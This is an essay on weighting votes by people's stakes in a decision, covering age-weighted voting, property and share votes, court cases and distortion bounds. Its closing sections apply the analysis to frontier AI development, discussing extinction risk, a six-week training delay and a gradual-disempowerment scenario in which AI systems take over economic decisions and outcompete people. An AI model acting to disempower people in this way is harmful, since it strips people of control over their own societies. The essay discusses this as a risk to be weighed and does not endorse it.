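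Ex post stakes can also show whether officials forecast well. If officials estimated a 1 in 100 risk of explosion for each of 1,000 stores, and 50 exploded instead of about ten, they should raise the neighbours' stakes next time. A single explosion wouldn't prove that the same estimate was wrong for Tara. A review could also check people's power. Arrhenius distinguishes a person's probable influence, the chance that their vote will be decisive, from their actual influence, the share of past decisions in which it was. If a group often turns out to have had a lot at stake but its votes are almost never decisive, the weights are probably wrong.

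Fung would correct who has influence over an organisation as the effects of its decisions change. If a town starts to build power plants that poison its neighbours, the neighbours gain a claim to influence its decisions. Because firms move to new places and governments take on new tasks, he expects periods in which organisations affect people who have no say, followed by reforms that include them.

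Fung describes a study in which Schmitz, Raggo and Bruno-van Vijfeljken (2011) asked leaders of international charities and similar groups who they should be accountable to. Their answers included the people their programmes were meant to help. But when asked who they were accountable to in practice, they mainly named donors and board members.

Fung's approach suits organisations that make many similar decisions, because the people harmed by one can influence the next. Even then, the town and the village could keep reversing each other's decisions. The villagers would get a vote once the incinerator harmed them, and they would close it. They would then lose their vote because it no longer affected them, and the town would reopen it. Fung could avoid this by letting people keep their say for as long as the organisation could easily start harming them again, but that means relying on ex ante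 stakes.

Correcting the electorate afterwards doesn't help if the people affected have already died or the decision can't be reversed. *Defining the demos* suggests limiting what a group may do to others instead of giving a vote to everyone it affects. The town could then vote without the villagers, but it wouldn't be allowed to poison them. Such a limit protects people before any harm occurs, although someone still has to decide how much risk the town may impose on them.

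## Stand-ins for stakes in law and institutions

Officials rarely estimate how much a decision will affect each person. They usually rely on a proxy, an observable fact such as age, residence or property, and treat everyone who shares it as having a similar stake. Residence is the most familiar proxy. A town lets its residents vote on its schools and buses because they usually have more to gain or lose than people who live elsewhere.

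Proxies are cheap to check and hard to fake, and people can challenge mistakes about them. Someone can prove their age or address, but not how much they would mind losing a library. But every proxy is wrong for some people. A residency rule, for example, gives a vote on a town's buses to a resident who is about to emigrate but not to a commuter who works there all week.

### Age and years of exposure

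In *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, Angell argues that young people should have more votes because they will live with the results for longer. Angell accepts Christiano's view that a parliament's decisions, taken together, affect people about equally, but only while they are alive. Someone who dies one year into a four-year parliament lives with its decisions for only a quarter of the term.

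By itself, this would only reduce the votes of people close to death. Angell adds that decisions often outlast the parliament that makes them. A new parliament can in theory repeal almost any law, but earlier choices such as Brexit limit what it can do in practice. If an election's effects last for decades, people's stakes in it fall gradually as they age.

How quickly stakes fall with age depends on how long the effects last. Suppose a 25-year-old has 55 years left to live, a 50-year-old has 30 and a 75-year-old has 12, and a decision affects them all equally in each year they live with it.

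| Effects last | Years for the 25-year-old | Years for the 50-year-old | Years for the 75-year-old | Youngest's stake compared with oldest's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 4 | 4 | 4 | equal |
| 20 years | 20 | 20 | 12 | 1.7 times |
| 50 years | 50 | 30 | 12 | 4.2 times |

As a first attempt, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests giving people aged 18 to 27 six votes each, with the number falling in steps to one at 68 (Marginal Revolution, *Age-Weighted Voting?*, 2019). By the figures in the table, a ratio of six to one is too steep even for effects that last 50 years, and much too steep for a law that the next parliament will replace. Angell claims only that weighting votes by age would usually match people's stakes better than equal votes do, and doesn't propose a rate.

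Bengtson and Albertsen (2023), in *The Voting Rights of Senior Citizens*, reach a similar conclusion about people aged 70 and over. They think the all-affected principle supports giving most older people less weight in most decisions, though this might no longer hold if laws lasted only about two years. But they reject a 1970 proposal to take the vote away from people at 70 or at retirement, because older people need a vote to protect interests such as pensions and health care.

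One way to allow for this is to use age weights only when a decision's effects will last. Nicola Mulkeen, a political philosopher interviewed in the European Economic and Social Committee's *Intergenerational Fairness*, wants an independent commission to look for proposals that risk serious long-term harm, such as a major new oil project. It could then call a referendum in which younger people's votes counted for more. Weighting only these votes fits the table better than using the same weights in every election. But the commission would have a lot of power, because calling a proposal long-term could change which side wins.

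Age understates the stakes of people whom a decision affects unusually strongly in the years they have left. Closing care homes may matter far more to an 85-year-old who lives in one than to a 25-year-old, even though the 25-year-old will live with the policy for longer. Angell accepts such errors because the proxy only has to do better than equal votes. That standard is fair for a general election, where errors on different issues may partly cancel out, but less convincing for a referendum on care homes.

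Children have the most years left, but Angell would give votes only to people who can live autonomously. Many 15-year-olds would probably qualify, and their votes would then count for more than anyone else's. Angell would also consider poverty as a proxy for stakes, because poor people can't easily replace public services with private ones.

### Reversals, lifetimes and interests after death

Poama and Volacu (2021), whom Bengtson and Albertsen quote, point out that time can also count in favour of older voters. Voters can often reverse a decision at a later election, and young people will have more chances to do so. Where an election affects everyone equally, older people might therefore deserve extra votes to make up for having fewer chances. Bengtson and Albertsen reply that this ignores the elections in which older people have already voted. The argument also seems to concern how much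 power people have over time rather than how much they have at stake in one decision.

If we care about power over a whole life, age weights have an advantage over equal votes. Suppose there is one election a year. With equal votes, someone who votes from 18 to 37 and then dies casts a third as many votes as someone who votes from 18 to 77. With MacAskill's weights, the person who dies young has a lifetime total of 110 votes and the other has 210, so the first gets just over half as many.

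Angell shows that people's votes could fall with age and still give everyone the same lifetime total. If Art lives through five elections and Bart through four, Art's votes might fall from about 33 to 7 and Bart's from 40 to 10, with each casting 100 in all. But Bart would have more votes than Art in the first election, although he will live with its results for less time. Officials would also need to know when both men would die.

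Another objection is that people care about what happens after they die, for example to their grandchildren. If such interests count forever, a few extra decades of life make almost no difference to a person's stake. Angell doubts that anything can harm people after their death, while Bengtson and Albertsen are more open to the idea. Suppose everyone's interests last for 50 years after death and count as much as they did in life. A permanent decision then matters for 105 years to the 25-year-old and for 62 to the 75-year-old, so the younger person's stake is 1.7 times as large, instead of 4.6 times.

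Angell also mentions Poama and Volacu's worry that the measurements needed to set the weights may be infeasible, but sets implementation aside. Using age as a proxy avoids part of the problem, because governments already know when people were born. But officials would still have to estimate how long a decision's effects will last. In the table, the ratio between the youngest and the oldest ranges from 1 to more than 4, depending on that duration.

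Older people have extra influence in many countries because they vote more often. In *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy*, Klemperer recommends compulsory voting instead of unequal votes. This would remove most of older people's turnout advantage without requiring anyone to set weights, but it wouldn't give young people more votes for having more at stake.

### Stigma and privacy

The philosopher Axel Gosseries objects that reducing the weight of older people's votes could damage their self-respect. Angell replies that equal votes may also damage young people's self-respect, since they have more at stake but no extra say. A government could also explain that giving someone's vote less weight doesn't make them a lesser person. But Angell concedes that the harm might be bad enough, and hard enough to prevent, to outweigh the case for weighting votes by age.

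Bengtson and Albertsen think it matters why people get fewer votes. If you give your only candy bar to a diabetic child with low blood sugar, you aren't treating the healthy child as inferior. Younger people can also expect to be old one day, so they have little reason to look down on those who have reached 70. This makes age a better candidate than most proxies, because people who get less weight for being childless or rich may stay childless or rich. But Bengtson and Albertsen warn that the message weights send depends on how a society already treats people. If it treats older people as inferior, there may be reason to give them more votes than everyone else.

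Extra votes can also be embarrassing to claim. Suppose a city gave more weight to people with serious illnesses in a vote on hospitals. These people would have to tell officials about their illness, and some would rather go without the extra votes, so the weights would miss some of the people they were meant for. This problem arises for illnesses, debts and religious beliefs, but not for ages and addresses, which officials already know.

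Finely measured weights can also threaten the secret ballot. If officials count weighted ballots by village and only one villager has seven votes, anyone who sees the ballots will know how that person voted. Weighting votes by a few broad age bands reduces this risk because many people share each weight. Privacy is therefore a reason to use a crude proxy even when officials could measure stakes more accurately.

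Another option is to give people with more at stake extra seats in a discussion. Flanigan and colleagues describe an Australian deliberative poll on reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. The organisers deliberately over-represented Indigenous people in some of the discussion groups. This gave them more influence on the discussion without changing the weight of anyone's vote.

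### Parents, taxpayers and landowners

American courts have had to decide when a government may use a proxy for a person's stakes to exclude voters. *Kramer v. Union Free School District No. 15* (1969), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a law that let residents of certain New York school districts vote in school elections only if they owned or leased taxable property in the district or had children in the local public schools. Kramer, a 31-year-old stockbroker who had no children and lived in his parents' home, could not vote in these elections.

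The Court assumed that New York might be allowed to limit the vote to people "primarily interested" in school affairs. But it required the exclusion to be necessary to promote a compelling state interest, and found that the law didn't identify those people precisely enough. Kramer couldn't vote even though he paid taxes and cared about the schools, while a young man who rented a flat and took no interest in them could. The Court struck down the law by five votes to three.

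Four years later, in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a much cruder proxy. A California district stored and distributed water for farms. Only landowners could vote for its directors, and they had one vote for every $100 of their land's assessed value. According to the opinion, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), the district covered 193,000 acres and had 77 residents, including 18 children. Most residents worked for one of the four corporations that farmed 85 per cent of the land.

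The majority held that the ordinary rule of equal votes didn't apply, because the district had a special, limited purpose and its activities affected landowners disproportionately. It didn't run schools or provide police, and it charged project costs to each piece of land according to how much it benefited. California therefore only had to show that its voting rules were reasonable, rather than meet the strict test from *Kramer*.

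Land value is a fairly good proxy for how much each owner will pay for a new canal, but a poor one for the harm a flood can do. Justice William Douglas, who dissented with two colleagues, described a 1969 flood. The directors could have diverted water into another lake bed but shelved the proposal. The J. G. Boswell Company farmed that lake bed under a lease and had enough votes to elect a majority of the directors. The flood crested about 15 feet above the level of one resident's home. Douglas also objected to letting corporations vote for a public body.

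The dissent seems strong, because people without land could lose their homes but had no vote. Even among landowners, assessed value measures wealth better than it measures stakes. A family whose whole living comes from land assessed at $20,000 would get 200 votes and a company with land assessed at $4 million would get 40,000, even if a flood would ruin the family and destroy only a tenth of the company's crop.

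In *Ball v. James* (1981), the Court extended *Salyer* to an Arizona district that gave landowners votes in proportion to their acreage. The district also sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people, including many in the Phoenix area, and earned most of its revenue from those sales. The five-to-four majority compared these people to the customers of a business. But customers can usually choose another seller, and a household that can't has a large stake in the price. Acreage doesn't measure that stake, since a family in a small flat may spend more of its income on electricity than a farmer with 500 acres.

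The Court tolerated far more error in the water cases than in *Kramer*. The rules in *Salyer* would probably have failed the strict test too, because they excluded residents whose homes the district could help protect from floods. If the only goal is to match votes to stakes, it is hard to see why a public body with a narrow purpose should be allowed to exclude more of the people it affects.

### One share, one vote

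Companies usually give shareholders one vote for each share. *Voting in Shareholders Meetings* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2021) models a shareholder's stake as the fraction of the company's shares they hold. Each share has the same claim on the profits, so if a merger will increase the company's value, someone with 10 per cent of the shares gains ten times as much from it as someone with 1 per cent. Shareholder voting is therefore about as close as any institution comes to giving votes in proportion to stakes, at least when stakes are measured in money.

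In the early nineteenth century, many companies gave each shareholder, rather than each share, one vote. Today, some cap the votes of large shareholders or give founders special shares with extra votes. In *Voting in corporations*, Alan Miller (2021) defends one share, one vote partly because other rules are easy to manipulate. Suppose a company gives each shareholder votes equal to the square root of their shares. Someone with 100 shares has 10 votes, but they can get 100 votes by splitting the shares among 100 companies they control. If large shareholders get disproportionately many votes instead, like-minded investors can pool their shares in one company to gain votes. Miller proves that a rule is immune to both tricks only if the result depends solely on the proportions of shares for and against.

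If a town gives each property owner the same number of votes, an owner can gain votes by splitting ownership of a house among several companies. Weighting votes by property value prevents this but gives rich owners more votes. Weighting votes by age avoids both problems, because people can't divide or sell their age.

Another argument for giving large shareholders more votes is that they may know more about the company. Bouton and colleagues find that this matters less if shareholders can cast fractions of a vote, because those who are unsure can cast only a small part of theirs. Shareholders can then make good collective use of what they know however the votes are distributed, as long as everyone has at least one. The number of votes each shareholder gets can therefore depend on other considerations, such as fairness.

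Allocating votes by shares leaves out everyone who doesn't own any. When a factory closes, a worker may lose her job and the whole town may suffer, but only shareholders vote. The number of shares a person owns also doesn't measure how much the company matters to her. A retired worker with all her savings in the company may have a thousandth of a billionaire's votes but much more to lose. Some investors bet against a company while holding its shares, and may gain if it does badly.

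### Who is a victim of climate change?

Courts also use proxies when they decide who may bring a case. The European Court of Human Rights generally hears complaints only from victims of a violation, not from people suing on behalf of the general public. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women.

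The Court set two conditions for an individual to count as a victim of a government's failure to act on climate change:

1. Climate change must expose the person to its effects with high intensity, so that the harm or risk to them is significant.
2. The person must have a pressing need for individual protection, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

The Court called this threshold especially high. To apply it, judges consider how likely, severe and lasting the effects are, and how vulnerable the person is. This is close to an ex ante stake, and the second condition resembles asking how much of a loss something else can make up for. None of the four women met the threshold, because the Court wasn't persuaded that any of them had a critical medical condition that heat might worsen and that available measures couldn't relieve.

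The association could still bring the case. It had to be lawfully established, have the purpose of defending people's human rights against climate change, and be genuinely qualified to represent those people. But it didn't have to show that any of its members would individually count as a victim. The Court found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life.

A low threshold for individuals would have let almost everyone in Europe sue, much as Goodin's reading of the all-affected principle gives almost everyone a vote. But a high threshold works badly for a risk that many people share. In the earlier unsafe water pipe example, none of the 1,000 water users had a large ex ante stake, although two of them would die. Letting an association sue allows a court to consider such risks together, but it doesn't help people whom no suitable association represents.

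The case also shows that age can be a misleading proxy for stakes. Age-weighted voting would give older women the least say on climate policy, even though heat is most dangerous to them. If each hot summer is five times as dangerous to a woman with 12 years left to live as to a woman with 55 years left, the older woman has slightly more at stake (12 × 5 = 60, compared with 55). But the younger woman will also grow old, probably in a hotter climate, so this comparison may understate her stake.

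### How accurate do the estimates have to be?

Distortion is the best option's total welfare divided by the winner's. It has no upper limit when everyone's vote counts equally, but Flanigan and colleagues find that some voting rules keep it below a fixed number if officials know everyone's stake exactly.

Suppose a town has three neighbourhoods of 30 residents each and can build a clinic in any one of them or in the centre. Everyone ranks their own neighbourhood first and the centre second, and each neighbourhood splits evenly over which of the other two comes last. A site is worth 1 to each resident who can reach it and 0 to everyone else. Residents can reach the site in their own neighbourhood but not those in the other two.

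| Site | First choices | Points (3, 2, 1, 0 by rank) | Worth if everyone can reach the centre | Worth if nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each neighbourhood | 30 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Centre | 0 | 180 | 90 | 0 |

As in the earlier choice of a clinic site, everyone has the same stake in both cases, so weighting the votes changes nothing. If the site with the most first choices wins, the neighbourhoods tie and the town builds in one of them. At worst, it gets 30 when it could have had 90, a distortion of 3. If the site with the most points wins, the town builds in the centre, which may be worth nothing, so distortion has no limit.

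Flanigan and colleagues prove that with m options, no rule that uses only rankings and one stake per person can guarantee a distortion below m − 1 unless it uses randomness. Plurality, which elects the option with the most first choices, comes close to this limit, guaranteeing a distortion of at most m if officials weight votes by each person's maximum or range.

The proof is short if each person's worst option is worth 0 to them, so that their stake is the value of their favourite. The winner gets at least 1/m of the weighted first choices, so it is worth at least 1/m of the total of everyone's stakes. No option is worth more than that total, because nobody values any option more than their favourite. The best option is therefore worth at most m times as much as the winner.

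If a rule can elect an option nobody ranks first, knowing people's stakes gives no such guarantee. Flanigan and colleagues find that most of the popular rules have this problem, including the points system in the example, known as the Borda count. So does any rule that always elects an option that beats every other head-to-head, as the centre beats each neighbourhood by 60 to 30. But these are worst cases, and in real elections the winner is usually many people's first choice. If a rule can draw lots, the limit can fall to roughly the square root of m.

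Since overestimating stakes by factors of up to δ multiplies distortion by at most δ, weighted plurality guarantees a distortion of at most δ × m. With four options (m = 4) and errors of up to a factor of five (δ = 5), the winner provides at least a twentieth of the best option's welfare. This guarantee is weak, but equal votes provide none, and the actual loss will often be far smaller.

The results assume that people vote honestly for what is best for them, and that we can compare and add up their welfare. They also assume that the number used as a stake measures how much the options matter to the person. A town could use weights based on autonomy or legal rights instead, but the theorem's limit on the loss of welfare would no longer apply.

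Flanigan and colleagues suggest that voters divide a fixed budget of influence among several elections, so officials don't need to estimate their stakes. A city might combine a vote on bus routes with one on where to repair potholes, so that drivers and people without cars each have something important to vote on. In the version the researchers analyse, each extra unit of weight on an election uses up more of the budget than the last. Distortion in each election is then at most δ × m², where δ is now the largest ratio between two voters' total stakes. This bound assumes that voters have no idea how others will vote and think their chance of deciding an election rises in proportion to the weight they put on it.

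The results also suggest why excluding people is riskier than giving them too little weight. If officials give someone half the votes they should have, the error is a factor of two. If they give no votes to someone with a real stake, as in *Kramer* and *Salyer*, no finite δ describes the error, and the guarantee no longer holds. But giving the residents in *Salyer* one vote each would hardly have helped, because the Boswell company alone had more than 37,000 votes.

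## Stakes in the decision to develop a frontier AI model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies decide when to train the next one, and hardly anyone outside them has a vote. A new model might help cure diseases and make people much richer. It might also lead to a catastrophe that kills everyone, or to a world in which people live comfortably but have little influence. How much a person stands to gain or lose depends on which measure of stakes is used.

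| Outcome | Welfare | Interests | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | loss of all future well-being | loss of life, and so of everything else on the list | loss of every unfinished plan |
| People stay rich but lose influence | probably a gain | better health and more money | possibly a large loss |
| AI cures diseases and raises incomes | a gain, largest for sick and poor people | better health and more money | more time and more options |

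Nobody knows which of these will happen, so anyone who wants to weight votes on developing the model has to use ex ante stakes.

### Longer life or sudden death

Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately, and will otherwise give everyone 20 extra years of life. Without the model, Maya, who is 25, has 60 years left, and George, who is 80, has 9.

| | Maya | George |
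|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in years | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |
| Expected loss in years | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |
| Net expected stake | 12 | 17.1 |
| Gross expected stake | 24 | 18.9 |

George has more at stake if gains and losses cancel out. Otherwise Maya does, because she has much more to lose.

With a 10 per cent risk, developing the model increases both people's life expectancy, so they have no reason to disagree. With a 30 per cent risk, Maya would lose 4 years on average and George would gain 11.3. In a country with equal numbers of people like Maya and George, George's side would win by 11.3 to 4 if votes were weighted by net stakes, but Maya's side would win by 32 to 16.7 if they were weighted by gross stakes. Developing the model would add years of life in total, but only by making people like Maya take a gamble that shortens their lives on average.

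Angell's argument for giving young people more votes fits the gross measure of stakes here, but George has more at stake on the net measure because he has little time left to lose.

### Does everyone have an equal stake in extinction?

If we treat survival as a single vital interest, everyone has an equal stake in preventing human extinction, since everyone would die. If survival has an importance of 10, Maya and George would each lose all 10 points in an extinction, so a 10 per cent risk of extinction puts 1 point at stake for each of them.

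If we count years of life, people have unequal stakes in preventing extinction. Maya would lose 60 years and George 9, so her stake is nearly seven times his. The ratio doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, because the probability reduces both stakes by the same proportion.

On an autonomy measure, a person's stakes depend on their plans. Suppose George has spent 40 years building up a school that he expects to outlast him. If he dies at 89, the school carries on, but if everyone dies now, it ends with him. Maya has no settled plans yet. If we count only existing plans, George may have more at stake than she does. If we also count the ability to make new plans, Maya probably has more at stake, because she loses 60 years in which she could have made them.

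Treating survival as one interest seems easiest to defend when dividing up votes. Officials would struggle to tell George that being killed matters only about a seventh as much when it happens to him. But even if people have equal stakes in extinction, their stakes in a decision that risks it can differ. Suppose George has a 1 in 3 chance of being alive in ten years without the model, and Maya has a 99 per cent chance. With the model, both have about a 90 per cent chance. The model raises George's chance of survival by about 57 percentage points and lowers Maya's by about 9. A measure that counts only survival over those ten years would give George a stake in developing the model more than six times as large as Maya's stake in stopping it.

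### How much risk is more income worth?

Many of the hoped-for gains are in income, which is hard to compare with a risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones compares the two by estimating how much people would pay for a longer life. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent for each year people use it, compared with about 2 per cent a year in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also brings a 1 or 2 per cent chance of human extinction. He says he made these risks up to illustrate the trade-off. What the average person stands to lose is worth six years' consumption, so a 1 per cent risk means an expected loss of 6 per cent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so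 the AI is worth using. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent and people should shut the AI down immediately.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive is worth more in money. At a 1 per cent risk, they should stop developing AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich they are. When γ is 2 or more, welfare cannot exceed a fixed limit.

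| γ | Years of use | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 per cent |

This model treats everyone as an average American, but Jones points out that people with different incomes would feel very differently about the gamble. We can estimate their stakes with his formula. With γ = 2, a person's welfare is 7 − 40,000/c, where c is their yearly consumption in dollars and death counts as 0. Suppose an AI model has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise permanently raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent. The last column gives the certain change in yearly consumption that would matter as much to each person as this gamble.

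| Yearly consumption | Welfare without the model | Expected welfare with it | Stake in welfare | Stake in dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 0.08, for | about 800 |
| $40,000 | 6.00 | 5.97 | 0.03, against | about 1,200 |
| $80,000 | 6.50 | 6.41 | 0.09, against | about 11,700 |

The poorest person supports development and the richest opposes it, with welfare stakes of about the same size. In dollars, the richest person's stake is about 14 times as large, so weighting votes by willingness to pay would give one rich opponent about as much weight as 14 poor supporters. The poorest person's support depends on getting a share of the growth. If all the growth went to the companies' shareholders, someone without shares would face the same risk with no benefit in return.

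With γ = 2, even infinite wealth can raise welfare only to 7. The person who consumes $40,000 a year is already at 6, so they should refuse any risk above 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent, however rich AI might make them. The limit is about 29 per cent for the poorest person and 7 per cent for the richest. Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also makes them live longer, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

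### A life expectancy of 1,400 years

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, might cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average.

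If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, developing it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't think people should simply accept a 97 per cent risk. He points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, so an extra year probably matters less to someone who will live for centuries. His later models allow for this and for people caring less about the distant future. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

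His assumptions change the comparison between Maya and George. If superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives them both another 1,400 years, Maya's net stake is 1,200 years and George's is 1,251, while their gross stakes are about 1,212 and 1,253. George now has more at stake on both measures, but only by about 4 per cent, because the possible gain is so much larger than the years either of them has left. If officials expected such large gains, there would be little reason to weight votes by age.

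The result is very different if years after the age of 70 add nothing to a life, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. Maya would have 45 years to lose and nothing to gain in length of life, so her stake would be 4.5 years against developing the model. George would have no stake. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that people like George care a lot about staying alive.

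People may not vote the way these calculations suggest. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most younger people. But he may think the risk is higher, and Bostrom accepts that people also care about their grandchildren and future generations.

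### Which comparisons depend on the risk?

These results depend on contested probabilities. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the right choices can make the risks very small (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). But some comparisons between people hold for almost any probability. The table uses the earlier example, in which the model may give everyone 20 extra years.

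| Comparison | Risks of catastrophe for which it holds |
|---|---|
| Extinction would cost Maya more years than George | any |
| George should accept a larger risk than Maya | any (his limit is 69 per cent and hers is 25) |
| George has the larger net stake | below about 37 per cent |
| Maya has the larger gross stake | any |

The last comparison holds for any probability only because both people stand to gain the same 20 years. If the model instead gave them the same total life expectancy, as in Bostrom's example, Maya's gross stake would be larger only if the risk were above 50 per cent. So officials would need to know what kind of medical progress to expect before comparing people's gross stakes, and that may be as hard to predict as the risk.

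George's higher limit also depends on timing. If the new treatments took 15 years to arrive, he would probably be dead by then. He would face the same risk as Maya with little chance of benefiting, and should oppose the model even if the risk were small.

Comparisons between countries are more reliable. A 25-year-old in Lagos with 60 years left to live would lose as much in a global catastrophe as Maya would in San Francisco, whatever its probability. If AI companies create even a small risk to everyone, their location in the United States is a poor reason to give only Americans a say. Americans may gain more from the companies' taxes and profits, so on the net measure the person in Lagos could have a stronger reason than Maya to oppose the model.

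### Richer people with less control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without a sudden catastrophe. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI can do almost all the work, companies can manage without employees, and governments can tax AI profits instead of wages. People may still be able to vote and buy things, but companies and governments will have less reason to respond.

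In a milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich. They might own shares or receive a basic income from the government. But AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, and most economic activity eventually has little to do with what people want.

Suppose this happens to Maya and her income doubles. Her welfare has probably increased. Whether she has lost autonomy depends on how it is measured. If autonomy is only her ability to carry out her own plans, she may have gained some, since she has more money and free time. But she would lose a central plan if she had built her life around her job or local politics. If autonomy also includes governing oneself together with others, as Warren's idea of self-determination does, she has lost a great deal even if she never wanted to go into politics. Welfare and autonomy therefore clearly diverge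 only on this broader view.

The narrower view leaves out that Maya can no longer do much to protect her options. She can pursue her plans only as long as institutions that don't need her continue to provide for her. Kulveit and colleagues also describe absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can hardly afford necessities. Maya would then lose on all three measures. If officials looked only at how well off people were each year, they might record nothing but gains until people had lost the power to change course. An ex ante stake should include the chance of this, on a welfare measure as well as an autonomy measure.

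*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't estimate how likely this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled while companies still needed many workers, people would keep much more of their influence.

### A six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes CEO Amodei's explanation that the company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks because he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. He considers the delay very substantial because the leading American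 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A person's stake in the delay is the difference it makes to them whether training starts in November or January. If we instead compare each option with the status quo, in which the new model doesn't exist, people may have an enormous stake, since the model could change or end their lives. But that would be true for either start date, just as both motorway routes would have demolished the same house.

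That difference may be much smaller than six weeks, because Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay and could make up some of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The model's median estimate is that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. By that estimate, officials who assumed that everything would happen six weeks later would overstate the delay by a factor of 14 to 21.

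Suppose the model with a 10 per cent risk and 20 extra years of life arrives three days late. If people have the same chance of dying each year, as Bostrom assumes, the cost of the delay is

cost = (length of delay ÷ years left) × net expected gain from the model

Maya's loss from the delay is three days divided by 60 years, times 12 years, or 0.6 days. George's is three days divided by 9 years, times 17.1 years, or 5.7 days. But the delay may make the model safer. For Maya, a cut in the risk is worth 80 years times the size of the cut, and for George it is worth 29 years times that size. Each person's stake in the delay is this gain minus their loss.

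| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | Maya's stake | George's stake |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 days, against the delay | 5.7 days, against |
| 0.01 percentage points | 2.3 days, for | 4.6 days, against |
| 0.1 percentage points | 28.6 days, for | 4.9 days, for |

The most important question is therefore how much safer the extra time makes the model, which we can't learn from the estimate of 2 to 3 days. Using the wrong baseline can also reverse the conclusion about whether someone should support a delay. If officials counted the full six weeks, they would estimate George's loss at 80 days and conclude that he should oppose even a delay that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

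George needs a cut in risk 26 times as large as Maya does before the delay is worth it to him. If the initial risk were lower than 10 per cent, the multiple would be smaller, but never less than 18. This supports Bostrom's general claim that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want superintelligence soon than young and comfortable people, who can more easily wait. But he finds that the best delay for everyone is usually a few years at most, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. He also thinks that safety research will advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. By that reasoning, Anthropic might gain more from six weeks between training a model and releasing it than from six weeks before training.

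People may have much more at stake in a rule that requires a two-week wait for every new frontier model than in one six-week delay. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. Lifland expects that if this continued, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

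### One company or all of them

A person's stake in whether one company develops a model can be very different from their stake in whether anyone does. Suppose five companies are each about to train a model. Each model independently has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, so the total risk is about 10 per cent. Any one of the models would provide the 20 extra years.

| Choice | Maya's stake | George's stake |
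|---|---|---|
| One company stops and four continue | 1.5 years, for stopping | 0.5 years, for stopping |
| All five companies stop | 12.3 years, against stopping | 17.2 years, against stopping |

If one company stops, Maya and George still get the benefits from the others and face less risk. If all five stop, the risk disappears but so do the benefits. They could therefore vote for any one company to stop and against all five stopping without contradicting themselves. Maya also has nearly three times as much at stake as George in a single company's decision, but less than he does in a decision covering all five. Officials therefore can't work out people's stakes in the whole industry by adding up their stakes in each company.

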